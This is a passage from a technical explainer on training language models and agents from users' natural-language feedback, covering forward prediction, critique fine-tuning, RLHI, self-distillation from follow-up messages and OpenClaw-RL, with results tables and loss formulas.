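| The answer after a mistake, but only half of the rewards | 98 / 81 / 59 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 99 |
| The answer after a mistake, but no rewards | 20 / 22 / 29 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 / 99 |
| A mix of expert answers and yes-or-no feedback | 99 / 98 / 98 | 28 / 64 / 67 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| The answer, if the learner asks for help after a mistake | 99 / 89 / 83 | 23 / 15 / 21 | 95 / 90 / 84 |
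| A relevant fact, if the learner asks for help after a mistake | 99 / 96 / 84 | 23 / 30 / 48 | 97 / 95 / 91 |

In the row without rewards, imitation has nothing to copy, but forward prediction learns to answer almost every question correctly from the teacher's words alone. How often the policy was right hardly affects this result, because the teacher states the right answer after a wrong one.

Plain "yes" and "no" work much less well when the policy is usually wrong. Most replies are then "no", so the network can predict them without knowing the answer. (Imitation does surprisingly well with the policy that is right 1% of the time, probably because some of its random guesses among a few places also earned rewards.)

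Forward prediction also did badly when the learner had to ask "Can you help me?" before getting a useful reply. Weston attributes this to the gap between the original question and the feedback, which makes the two harder to connect. But the gap can't fully explain the result, because forward prediction did better than imitating rewarded answers on the film questions, where the learner also had to ask for the answer. Forward prediction reached 67%, 52% and 44% there, compared with 52%, 34% and 26% for imitation. The much larger training set for the film questions may have helped.

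Combining forward prediction with imitation gave the best overall results. Averaged over the ten kinds of feedback, the combination answered 69%, 60% and 50% of the film questions correctly, compared with 52%, 45% and 40% for forward prediction alone. The two methods partly compensate for each other, since forward prediction doesn't use rewards and imitation doesn't use the teacher's words.

Weston was concerned that the policy's wrong answers were spread too evenly to be realistic, since real learners tend to repeat particular mistakes. In another test with yes-or-no feedback, the policy was right half the time and otherwise either guessed at random or said "bathroom", with equal probability. Forward prediction's accuracy fell from 93% to 68%.

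A shortcut may explain this. If there are six equally likely places, "bathroom" would be right only about 35% of the time, compared with about 72% for other answers. A network could predict "no" after "bathroom" and "yes" after anything else, and be correct about 69% of the time without using the story. With evenly spread guesses, the best it could do without the story is 58%. The more predictable the learner's mistakes are, the less information about the answer the network needs to predict the reply.

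### When the learner runs out of mistakes

Weston used a fixed policy as a stand-in for the learner's own answers. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), the learner answered the questions itself. In each round, it answered the whole set of bAbI questions, received the teacher's replies and trained on them until it stopped improving.

Forward prediction was 99%, 96% and 100% accurate in the first three rounds, then 30%, 100% and 29% accurate in the next three. By the third round, the learner was almost always right, so nearly all the teacher's new replies were some form of "yes". A network can predict those replies without using the story, and training on them destroyed what it had learned. Its mistakes then led to many corrections, which allowed it to recover. CraftAssist's parser had the reverse problem when its new training data contained only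 failures.

Li and colleagues found two remedies that each worked on its own. One was to keep the replies from earlier rounds, group them by type and train equally on each group, which kept accuracy at 97% or above. The other was to answer at random half the time, so that there were always some mistakes to correct. When only a quarter of answers were random, accuracy still fell to 26% in the fourth round. Balancing the replies seems much more practical, since real users would hardly put up with so many random answers. Adding imitation of rewarded answers also kept the learner fairly stable, with accuracy between 94% and 99%.

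The researchers also tested the method with people. They trained a network on 1,000 film questions with known answers, then had crowd workers comment on its answers to 10,000 more. The comments were much more varied than the simulated teacher's. For example, when the network named a genre instead of a writer, one worker pointed out the confusion and suggested two possible writers.

| Training after the first 1,000 questions | Correct answers |
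|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| Rewards for all right answers | 37.5% |
| Comments only, without using the first 1,000 answers | 35.8% |
| Comments, plus the first 1,000 answers | 43.1% |
| Comments, rewards and the first 1,000 answers | 44.1% |

The comments raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the starting network, compared with about 4 for rewards on the same answers. Adding the rewards to the comments raised it by only 1 more point. But the workers could see the right answers while writing, which would make their comments more useful than those of ordinary users, who ask because they don't know the answer.

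### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

Film questions usually have a short list of right answers. In casual conversation, a great many replies may be acceptable, and people rarely say "correct" or "incorrect". Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, adapted forward prediction to this setting with what they called the self-feeding chatbot. It chooses its replies from about 128,000 messages that people had written in earlier conversations, and works as follows:

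1. After each message from the user, a classifier estimates how satisfied the user is with the chatbot's last reply. The researchers trained it on 1,000 conversation excerpts that users had rated.
2. If the estimate is 0.5 or higher, the conversation continues, and the user's message becomes an example of what to say in such a situation.
3. If the estimate is lower, the chatbot apologises and asks, "What should I have said instead?" It stores the user's response with the conversation up to the point before its bad reply, then asks for a new topic.
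4. The chatbot later retrains on the original conversations, the messages from satisfied users, and the task of predicting what users said when it asked for feedback.

In one conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot preferred the beach or the woods for a picnic, and it replied that it was going to the doctor about its knees. The user objected. When the chatbot asked for feedback, the user said it could have picked the beach or the woods. The chatbot couldn't simply copy this feedback as its answer the next time someone asked about picnics.

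In a sample of 200 feedback responses, 53% were sentences that the chatbot could have used as they were. The rest were suggestions such as "you could say…", instructions such as to answer the question, or lists of possible replies. The researchers didn't rewrite any of the feedback. They trained the same network to predict both feedback and normal replies, with a marker to show which was which. Predicting feedback, for example that it will mention beaches and woods, requires much the same understanding as giving a sensible reply.

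Hancock and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the chatbot picked the reply that a person had actually given from a list of 20.

| Training data | With 20,000 original examples | With 131,000 original examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Plus 60,000 feedback responses | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

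Adding 20,000 feedback responses helped about as much, on average, as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because each feedback response concerned something the chatbot had got wrong. Feedback on a more recent version of the chatbot also helped slightly more. When the researchers retrained the chatbot halfway through collecting 40,000 responses, its final accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 36.7% when they collected them all with the same version.

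The total improvement fell from 9.4 points to 1.6 with more original data, so the method is most attractive where conversations are scarce, as they usually are for rare tasks. But the accuracy figures come from tests in which the chatbot chose among 20 replies, 19 of them taken at random from other conversations. They don't show how much more enjoyable the retrained chatbot would be to talk to.

### Noticing a mistake

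The chatbot's questions are useful only if it asks them at the right time. Several good replies may be equally likely in a casual conversation, so the chatbot may be unsure what to say even when its chosen reply is good. Its uncertainty is therefore often a poor guide to when it should ask.

The researchers compared the approaches using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that really were mistakes) with recall (the share of mistakes that were flagged):

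F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best uncertainty threshold had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.99, for an F1 score of 0.56. It flagged nearly everything, so about six in ten apologies would have been unnecessary. The satisfaction classifier scored 0.84 on all three measures. A hand-written list of phrases that express annoyance had a precision of 0.91 but a recall of only 0.27.

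The classifier has an advantage because it uses the user's reaction, such as "what are you talking about?", while the uncertainty measure is calculated before the chatbot replies. So the classifier is a good way to find training examples, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. For an agent that deletes files or books flights, asking afterwards may be too late. The test also left out replies that users had rated 2 out of 5, which removed some of the more ambiguous cases.

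Hancock and colleagues also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, but this made it much worse. Adding 33,000 of these replies to 20,000 original examples reduced accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%, and keeping only those that the classifier judged satisfactory still reduced it to 22.7%. The classifier can recognise an annoyed user fairly easily, but recognising a good reply is almost as difficult as producing one, so training on the chatbot's replies reinforced many of its mistakes.

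### From short replies to written critiques

The memory network chose the teacher's reply from a list, while a language model can write out an entire critique, word by word. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested whether predicting critiques alone could improve a model's own answers. They took 50,000 questions, mostly about mathematics and science, with answers of uneven quality. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer. The model then learned to maximise

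log *P*(critique, given the question and the answer).

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not practice writing answers during this training, but the tests required it to solve problems. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 57.1% after it trained on critiques of the original answers. Training on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions raised the average only to 50.4%, and training on the original answers themselves lowered it to 35.1%. By one count, more than half of the original answers were wrong. Bad answers can therefore still be useful for training if someone explains what is wrong with them.

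These critiques were detailed, and the critic often had to work through the problem to judge the answer, so the critiques contained much of the same information as a demonstration. A user's "that can't be right" would be far less informative. With critiques from the smaller GPT-4o mini, the average fell to 52.0%, which was still higher than the average from imitating GPT-4o's answers.

Song and colleagues added critique prediction to reinforcement learning, in a method they call feedback modeling. The model attempts a problem, receives a critique and tries again. Training then maximises

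*J* − λ × *L*,

where *J* is the expected total reward over both attempts, and *L* is the average of −log *P*(critique, given the problem and the attempt). The weight λ determines how much the critiques matter compared with the reward. The critique is available only during training, and the tests score the model's first attempt.

| Share of problems solved on the first attempt | Before training | Reward only | Reward and critique prediction |
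|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 90.5% |
| General mathematics test | 37.6% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

The gains were largest on puzzles that the model could hardly solve at first. On these puzzles, every attempt in a group often fails, so the rewards don't distinguish between them, but a critique can explain a different error in each attempt. Song and colleagues show, for a simplified model, that if a fraction ε of attempts succeed, reliably estimating even one direction of improvement from rewards takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, which would be about 17 for the liar puzzles. Predicting critiques can also train parts of the model's internal representation that rare successes hardly affect.

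The smaller gain on mathematics may be more typical of varied tasks, because the training and test puzzles were very similar, while the mathematics problems came from different collections. The teacher that wrote the critiques was also a much larger model, with considerably more knowledge than the 8-billion-parameter learner.

### Predicting what happens next is sometimes not enough

Agents that use tools also get replies from those tools, such as a customer's record or an error message. These replies are plentiful, and nobody has to write them specially. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to predict them in simulated customer service for a shop. Training on prediction alone lowered the share of tasks the agent completed within four attempts from 27.2% to 20.1%.

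This is likely because a database returns a record whether or not looking it up was a good idea. Predicting the record teaches the agent what an action will do, but not which action to choose. Predicting a teacher's reply, such as "No, the answer is kitchen", teaches both. Weston's network also had to make its prediction using the same probabilities it used to choose an answer, while a language model can learn to predict results without improving its choices.

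When Guo and colleagues combined prediction with training on how the agent would have acted had it known the result, the success rate rose to 38.7%. The second kind of training alone reached only 29.4%. It also improved the agent's predictions. On a fixed set of test interactions, the agent predicted 37% of tool results correctly when trained on prediction alone, and 73% when trained on both. Reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task reached a success rate of 33.3%, lower than the combined training, in which the agent was never told whether it had succeeded.

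### Learning to use feedback during a conversation

The methods described so far use comments to improve later answers. A model also needs to use a comment during the conversation in which it receives it. Cook and colleagues trained this ability by turning mathematics problems into conversations. A student model attempts the problem, and a teacher model that knows the solution points out mistakes without giving away the answer. The student gets up to four turns and receives one reward for the whole conversation, based on whether it solves the problem.

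Training on mathematics also helped the student learn from feedback on programming problems, and training on programming helped with mathematics. Students that had practised with at most four turns kept improving for up to ten turns. A stronger teacher helped a lot when it gave feedback during the test, but helped much less during training. This suggests that the student was learning a general skill, not just the teacher's knowledge.

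The training also helped when a problem was revealed over several turns, as requests often are. On mathematics problems presented this way, the model's success rate rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, although it had practised only on complete problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers raised it to 63.7%. On the complete versions, both kinds of training reached about 94%, so the gap appears only when the model has to use what it learns during the conversation.

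Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern after training on conversations about mathematics. With a teacher's help, its score rose from 42% to 56% on language puzzles, from 33.3% to 37.0% on competitive programming and from 20.5% to 23.6% on visual puzzles. Training on single answers hardly changed these scores. On ten other tasks without a teacher, including mazes and word games, the average rose by about 5 points, although the score on a code-editing test fell from 21.3% to 18.7%. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a wrong answer word for word after the teacher had explained the error.

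Some improvement over a conversation comes from trying again. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem and compared three conditions. The table shows the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first attempt to the last.

| Problems | No feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
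|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Visual puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Models that retried without feedback gained about half as much as they did with their best teacher. Retrying still gives a model a little information, because the attempts stop once an answer is right, so another turn means that the last answer was wrong. The teacher's words may contribute somewhat less than the table suggests, since Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. They also found that the gain depended much more on the student than on the teacher. Good feedback is of limited use to a model that can't act on it, a weakness that Cook and colleagues' training addresses.

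### When the learner becomes its own critic

A model that can predict a teacher's critique can also write one when there is no teacher. It answers a question, predicts what the teacher would say about the answer, and uses that prediction to revise the answer. Song and colleagues tried this on the liar puzzles and on mathematics for up to five rounds of revision. Models trained to predict critiques improved more from their own criticism than models trained only with rewards, even when those rewards also depended on how much the criticism helped. Most of the benefit came in the first few revisions.

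Gemini 2.5 Flash also learned to do this. After it had practised predicting the teacher's critiques of its mathematics, it corrected its own attempts without seeing the solution, and did better than when it received feedback from a teacher that knew the answer. The models that Cupiał and colleagues tested had not practised this, and their own feedback added only 1.5 to 6 points to the gain from retrying.

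Self-criticism works here because a mathematics question contains everything needed to solve it. A model can recheck its algebra, but rereading its answer won't reveal that Kate prefers tea when she is sleepy, so it still needs feedback from the user to correct that kind of mistake.

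## Turning a user's correction into a training target

When a user tells an agent "that's not what I asked for", the message contains neither the right answer nor a score. Forward prediction trains the model to predict the message. The alternative is to convert the message into a target for ordinary training. Researchers have done this by inferring what the person values from the message, by having the model rewrite its answer and training it on the rewrite, and by comparing the probability the model assigns to its original answer with and without the complaint in its context.

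### Inferring a reward from words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) treated a comment as evidence about a hidden reward. In their game, a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but only the teacher can see the values. The learner has eight seconds, enough to reach one corner of the screen and collect some of the five shapes there. The teacher then types whatever they like, and the pair moves on to the next of ten levels.

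In the first experiment, 104 pairs of people played the game. Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had done ("Not a good move") in 63% of levels and described the objects ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%. They named something the learner should have done instead ("Top left would have been better") in only 6%. They tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

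A program then took the learner's place. It uses a standard tool to measure the sentiment ζ of a comment, from −30 for very negative to 30 for very positive. It also works out which kinds of object the comment is about. For praise or criticism, these are the objects the learner has just collected. For a missed alternative, they are the objects in the corner the teacher mentions, and for a description, the ones it names. The program records them as a list of proportions *f* and assumes that

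ζ = *f* · *w* + noise,

where *w* holds the unknown value of each kind of object. It starts with the guess that every value is zero and revises its estimates after each comment by Bayesian linear regression.

Suppose the robot collects equal numbers of pink squares and blue circles, and the teacher's reply has a sentiment of 17. Either kind of object could have prompted the praise, so both estimates rise to about 16. If the teacher then writes that blue circles are bad, with a sentiment of −16, the estimate for blue circles falls to about −15. The estimate for pink squares rises to about 45, because the program now credits them with all the earlier praise. No object is worth 45 points, but the program mainly uses these estimates to choose which corner to go to.

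Sumers and colleagues tested three versions with 148 new teachers. The basic version earned an average of 34.7% of the highest possible score. The second version added the assumptions that naming something without judging it ("pink circles") implies approval and that whatever the teacher leaves out is probably not worth collecting, and it earned 42.8%. The third, a small neural network trained on the earlier games, earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they could also see their score after each level.

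Descriptions were the most useful kind of comment. When the researchers gave the improved version one kind at a time, it scored 58% with descriptions, 50% with praise and criticism, and 32% with missed alternatives.

The main weakness is that programmers had to list the kinds of object and the words for them in advance. The comment "That house is too big" from the Minecraft proposal would be useful only if size were on the list. Nobody can write such a list for everything people might ask an assistant to do. The neural network didn't need the word list, but it misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

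### Rewriting the answer

A language model can often revise its answer when shown a user's comment on it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training method. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters summarised 100 Reddit posts, the researchers commented on each summary, and the model used each comment to write 20 new versions. The training target was the version whose embedding was most similar to the comment's, because comments often describe what the improved text should contain.

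After this training, evaluators preferred the model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% after training on the original summaries. The test used only 100 posts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Choosing by similarity also proved fragile. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) replaces it with another scoring method and suggests that similarity worked earlier because the comments were less diverse.

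Real users' comments are more diverse still. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for usable ones in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o sort the users' messages:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request later on | 40.4% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
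| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. Praise was rare, probably because satisfied users tend to leave. But the 26.5% includes many messages that aren't complaints. In one example, a user asks about the significance of wearing a hood in a fictional world, then asks how its different social classes see it, which could simply be the next question.

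The method, which Jin and colleagues call RLHI, works as follows:

1. The researchers select users with between 3 and 100 conversations who give meaningful feedback. They keep only the users' messages and have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they want to train, write new answers to them.
2. A language model summarises each user's preferences in up to five points, which the researchers call a persona.
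3. When a follow-up contains feedback, Llama revises its previous answer accordingly. Its instructions tell it not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that.
4. A reward model, meaning a separate model trained to score answers, compares the rewrite with the original in light of the persona. If the rewrite scores lower, the system discards it. Further filters remove pairs in which the original was very short or very bad, or in which the two scores are far apart, since a wide gap often comes from an unclear request.
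5. The rewrite and the original become a preference pair for training.

The first step creates a mismatch because the users were commenting on ChatGPT's answers, not Llama's. One user complained that an essay was shorter than the 2,000 words requested. If Llama's new essay is long enough, that complaint doesn't apply. The filters presumably catch some of these mismatches.

### The training objective

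Training maximises the average, over all pairs, of

log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) ) ] ).

Here *y*⁺ is the rewrite, *y*⁻ the original answer, *x* the conversation before that answer and *p* the persona. π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to each pair. Without *p*, this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs.

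The first logarithm in the square brackets measures how much more likely the rewrite has become since training began, and the second does the same for the original answer. At the start both are zero, so σ is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the rewrite about 150 times more likely and the original about 150 times less likely. The bracket is then about 10, and σ rises to 0.73. This pair's weight in the next update is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the rewrite hasn't yet gained much on the original.

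The user's comment shaped the rewrite but does not appear in the formula, so the model learns to give the better answer without being corrected first. The persona is meant to limit which users the lesson applies to. If a user asked for more statistics, the model should learn to include them for people who like evidence, not for everyone.

Many requests have no follow-up, so Jin and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need one. The model writes 64 answers to a request, the reward model scores them based on the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

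### How much the comments contributed

To test the models, the researchers set aside later conversations from 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 compare each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of how well a model follows instructions.

| Win rate | Overall, later conversations | Fit with the user's persona, when the model could see it | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
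|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% | 39.8% | 20.9% |
| Trained on new answers written without the comment | 46.3% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the comment | 52.0% | 62.5% | 35.2% |
| Trained on the best and worst of 64 answers | 51.3% | 62.3% | 77.9% |

In a small study with ten people, participants preferred the answers of both trained models to the original Llama's over 70% of the time.

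The second row is the most informative because its model went through the same process without using the user's comments. It still achieved 13.8 of the 19.5 points of overall improvement. The comments added only half a point on AlpacaEval and helped most with matching the persona, where they added 7.9 points. This makes sense, since trying again can produce a generally better answer but can't reveal what a particular person likes.

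Filtering mattered even more. Training on guided rewrites improved the result on later conversations by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 points without it. On the general tests, the gains were 17.7 and 3.3 points. Much of the improvement therefore probably reflects the reward model's criteria for a good answer, although the users' comments added some information.

Training on conversations from 1,268 people also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

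Jin and colleagues simulated users for reasoning problems because no public collection of real conversations existed. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the mistakes. The simulated user made comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" without explaining how to fix the mistake. Training on the solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised Llama's average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. It improved by about 5 points on both university-level mathematics and a broad test of knowledge, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of problem used in training.

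This fits Xu and colleagues' theoretical result that pointing to the first wrong step provides most of the benefit of feedback. But the simulated user always identified that step correctly, which an ordinary person who needs help with the problem often couldn't do. The experiment also didn't test rewriting without the comment, so some of the gain may again come from rewriting alone.

### Comparing the model with itself

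A rewrite may change much more than the user wanted. If a user asks for one fact to be corrected, the new answer might also have a different structure and tone, and training would treat all these changes as improvements. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) avoids this by keeping the original answer and identifying which parts the model would have been less likely to write if it had known the user's next message.

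The model first gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer in the usual way. The system then adds the user's follow-up to the request, with a note that this is a future message and that the model should use it to guide its answer. The model processes the same answer again and gives each token a new probability. The training signal for a token is

log *P*(token | request, follow-up, answer so far) − log *P*(token | request, answer so far).

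In one of the paper's examples, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model originally gave the opening "YES" a probability of 0.20, since it might also have begun with "Yes" or "Water". When the complaint is added to the context, that probability rises to 0.60, so the signal is log(0.60/0.20) ≈ +1.1. The probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.30 to 0.01, so its signal is log(0.01/0.30) ≈ −3.4. Training makes "YES" more likely and the comma much less likely even when the complaint is absent, so the model is more likely to stop after one word the next time someone asks for a yes or no.

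Researchers call this approach self-distillation because the model that sees the user's follow-up acts as a teacher for the same model without it. On average, the updates move the ordinary model's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The signal therefore largely identifies which parts of the answer to change, a problem known as credit assignment. A thumbs down would apply to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

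Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification, in which the total signal for an answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a correction term. This assumes that the model is a perfect reasoner that uses the follow-up as evidence about which answer came before it. Taken literally, the assumption seems to favour the answers that users complain about. "I said YES or NO only" is good evidence that the answer was too long, so a perfect reasoner would consider the long answer more likely. The method works because the researchers prompt the model to use the message as guidance. They describe their assumptions as idealised, and their experiments are better evidence for the method.

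### Results with real conversations

The main experiment used about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. The conversations kept ChatGPT's original answers, so the users' comments matched the answers, but the model being trained hadn't written those answers. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics and coding |
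|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with randomly chosen conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

Most of the changes are small, but nearly all are improvements. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six prompts. Training on the random conversations did little harm, even though nobody had checked whether they contained feedback. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains can't have come from copying those answers.

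One reason for this robustness may be that irrelevant messages produce almost no signal. In one example, a user asked for a friendly email to a teammate and then asked what 27 × 4 was. The second message was unrelated to the email, and the probabilities hardly changed. When the user instead followed up by asking for a more formal version, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received strongly negative signals.

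The method adapted quickly to individual simulated users. When one user preferred short, casual explanations for beginners, the updated model's answers beat the original's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. In another test, the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. Another model kept earlier preferences while learning new ones that were compatible with them. In each test, however, the same model both simulated the user and judged the results, and a different judge might have favored the updated model less often.

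Researchers who developed a competing method got weaker results. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* trained models on simulated feedback about their own answers. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 48.7. Training on preference pairs from the same conversations lowered both models' scores. This isn't a direct test of RLHI, since the quality of such pairs depends heavily on how researchers build and filter them.

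The paper argues that a single message often contains several lessons, some of which apply more widely than others. A user might correct a date, ask for an analogy about kitchens and request a poem. Every good answer to the original question needs the right date, but most people don't want the kitchen analogy, and the poem has nothing to do with the question. Plain self-distillation treats the whole message as guidance for future answers to similar requests.

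The competing method therefore has a model split each message into parts and classify each part by whether a fully correct answer to the original request could omit it. It uses self-distillation only for the parts that no correct answer could omit. It uses optional improvements to train a separate add-on that either leaves a finished answer unchanged or suggests a change. This raised the two models' scores to 55.9 and 53.2. When both types of feedback went through the same training, Ministral's score fell to 51.1. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the parts as necessary corrections, 43% as optional improvements and 38% as containing nothing useful to learn.

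### Agents that use tools

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's reply, an error message or a change on the screen. The system is named after OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on people's own computers.

A judge model looks at each action and the response that followed, and scores the action 1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. If the response contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. For example, "you should have checked the file first" produces both a score and a hint, while "that worked" produces only a score. The agent's model then re-evaluates its action with the hint in its prompt, much as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The total loss is the sum of a reinforcement-learning loss based on the score and a distillation loss based on the hint.

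A real user gets only one answer to each request, so for personal assistants OpenClaw-RL uses that answer's score directly instead of the usual comparison with a group of attempts. Judging and training run on separate servers, so the user doesn't have to wait for them.

Hints can make training unstable. A vague one may lead the model to prefer words that it would hardly ever have used, and the resulting probability ratios become extreme. Wang and colleagues limit this in two ways:

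- The judge writes several hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. At each position, it counts how many of the four most likely tokens stay among the top four.
- The system caps the difference in log probability, at 1 in the tests with personal assistants. The signals of −3.4 and +1.1 in the water example would become −1 and +1.

The distillation loss also covers the four most likely tokens at each position, not just the one the agent used. In the water example, it could directly reward ending the answer after "YES". Learning took about three times as long when the system used only the tokens in the actual answer.

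To test the system, the researchers simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who used the agent for mathematics homework. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

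| Average number of sessions | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints worked better together, probably because hints are more informative but many replies don't contain one. For a single user, though, the combined method was no faster than storing notes, and it ran on eight graphics processors. Training becomes more attractive when several people share a model. The preferences were also very simple, and a script could check two of them by looking for formatting or counting tokens.

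For longer tasks, the judge scored every step, and the system added this score to the reward for the final result. On mathematics problems where the agent could use tools, it scored 0.25 when trained with both, compared with 0.19 with the final reward alone. On tasks where it operated a computer through the screen, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31, but the agent had also trained on those tasks.

The judge's instructions count a tool's response as a success if it contains no error, so an agent could earn a good score for looking up a record it didn't need. Guo and colleagues have their agent reassess each action in light of both the user's request and the result, rather than apply a fixed rule, which gives it a chance to recognise that a successful search was pointless. OpenClaw-RL's judge also treats thanks as a sign of success, but *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found that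 simulated customers often thanked an agent for work that had failed.

### What the model must already be able to do

Sumers and colleagues' program needs little language understanding, but someone has to decide beforehand what a person might care about. Rewriting and self-distillation remove that restriction by relying on the model's existing ability to use a correction it reads. Training then makes the corrected behaviour permanent.

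Scheurer and colleagues tested this assumption by asking models to remove up to three named words from a sentence. The smallest version of GPT-3, with about 350 million parameters, succeeded 1% of the time, a version with 6.7 billion parameters 8.7%, and the largest 38.5%. Models of a few billion parameters are far more capable now. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained the most on AlpacaEval, but it was also the one that got noticeably worse at mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that smaller models, and those less trained to follow instructions, interpret follow-ups less reliably.

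If a model misunderstands the user and produces a bad rewrite, a reward model or a person can examine the text and throw it away. Self-distillation has no such step, so if the follow-up raises the probability of the wrong words, training reinforces them. OpenClaw-RL's choice of hints and its cap make the updates gentler, but they don't check whether the hint is right.

A rewrite is also better suited to teaching something new. Suppose an agent gives a company's address as London, and the user replies that the office has moved to Leeds. A rewrite contains the word "Leeds", so training on it makes that word more probable. Self-distillation makes "London" less probable, but it can reward "Leeds" only if that word was already a likely answer, because it trains on the words the model would have chosen. Self-distillation should therefore work well for changing habits the model can already vary,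 such as length and tone, and much less well for teaching the names and facts that come up in rare tasks. The published experiments mostly tested changes in habits.

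## Correcting an agent while it acts

People sometimes correct an agent before it finishes. If a robot is reaching for the wrong drawer, it makes sense to speak up before it opens the drawer. Such a correction can rescue the current attempt, but it is harder to interpret than a comment on a finished answer.

The agent first has to decide whether the person wants to end the task or change it. In the Minecraft proposal, the player said "stop" just before asking for every other block to be red, so an assistant that abandoned the tower would have misunderstood. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses recorded sessions to simulate users of coding agents, distinguishes between correcting a mistake, rejecting a piece of work, interrupting the agent and redirecting it, any of which could begin with just the word "stop".

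The agent also has to work out which action the person is objecting to, because people take time to react and the agent may be doing something else by the time they speak. Then it has to decide what to keep. If it has built half a tower in the wrong colour, starting again wastes good work, but changing only the remaining blocks leaves the lower half in the wrong colour.

### Button presses in a card game

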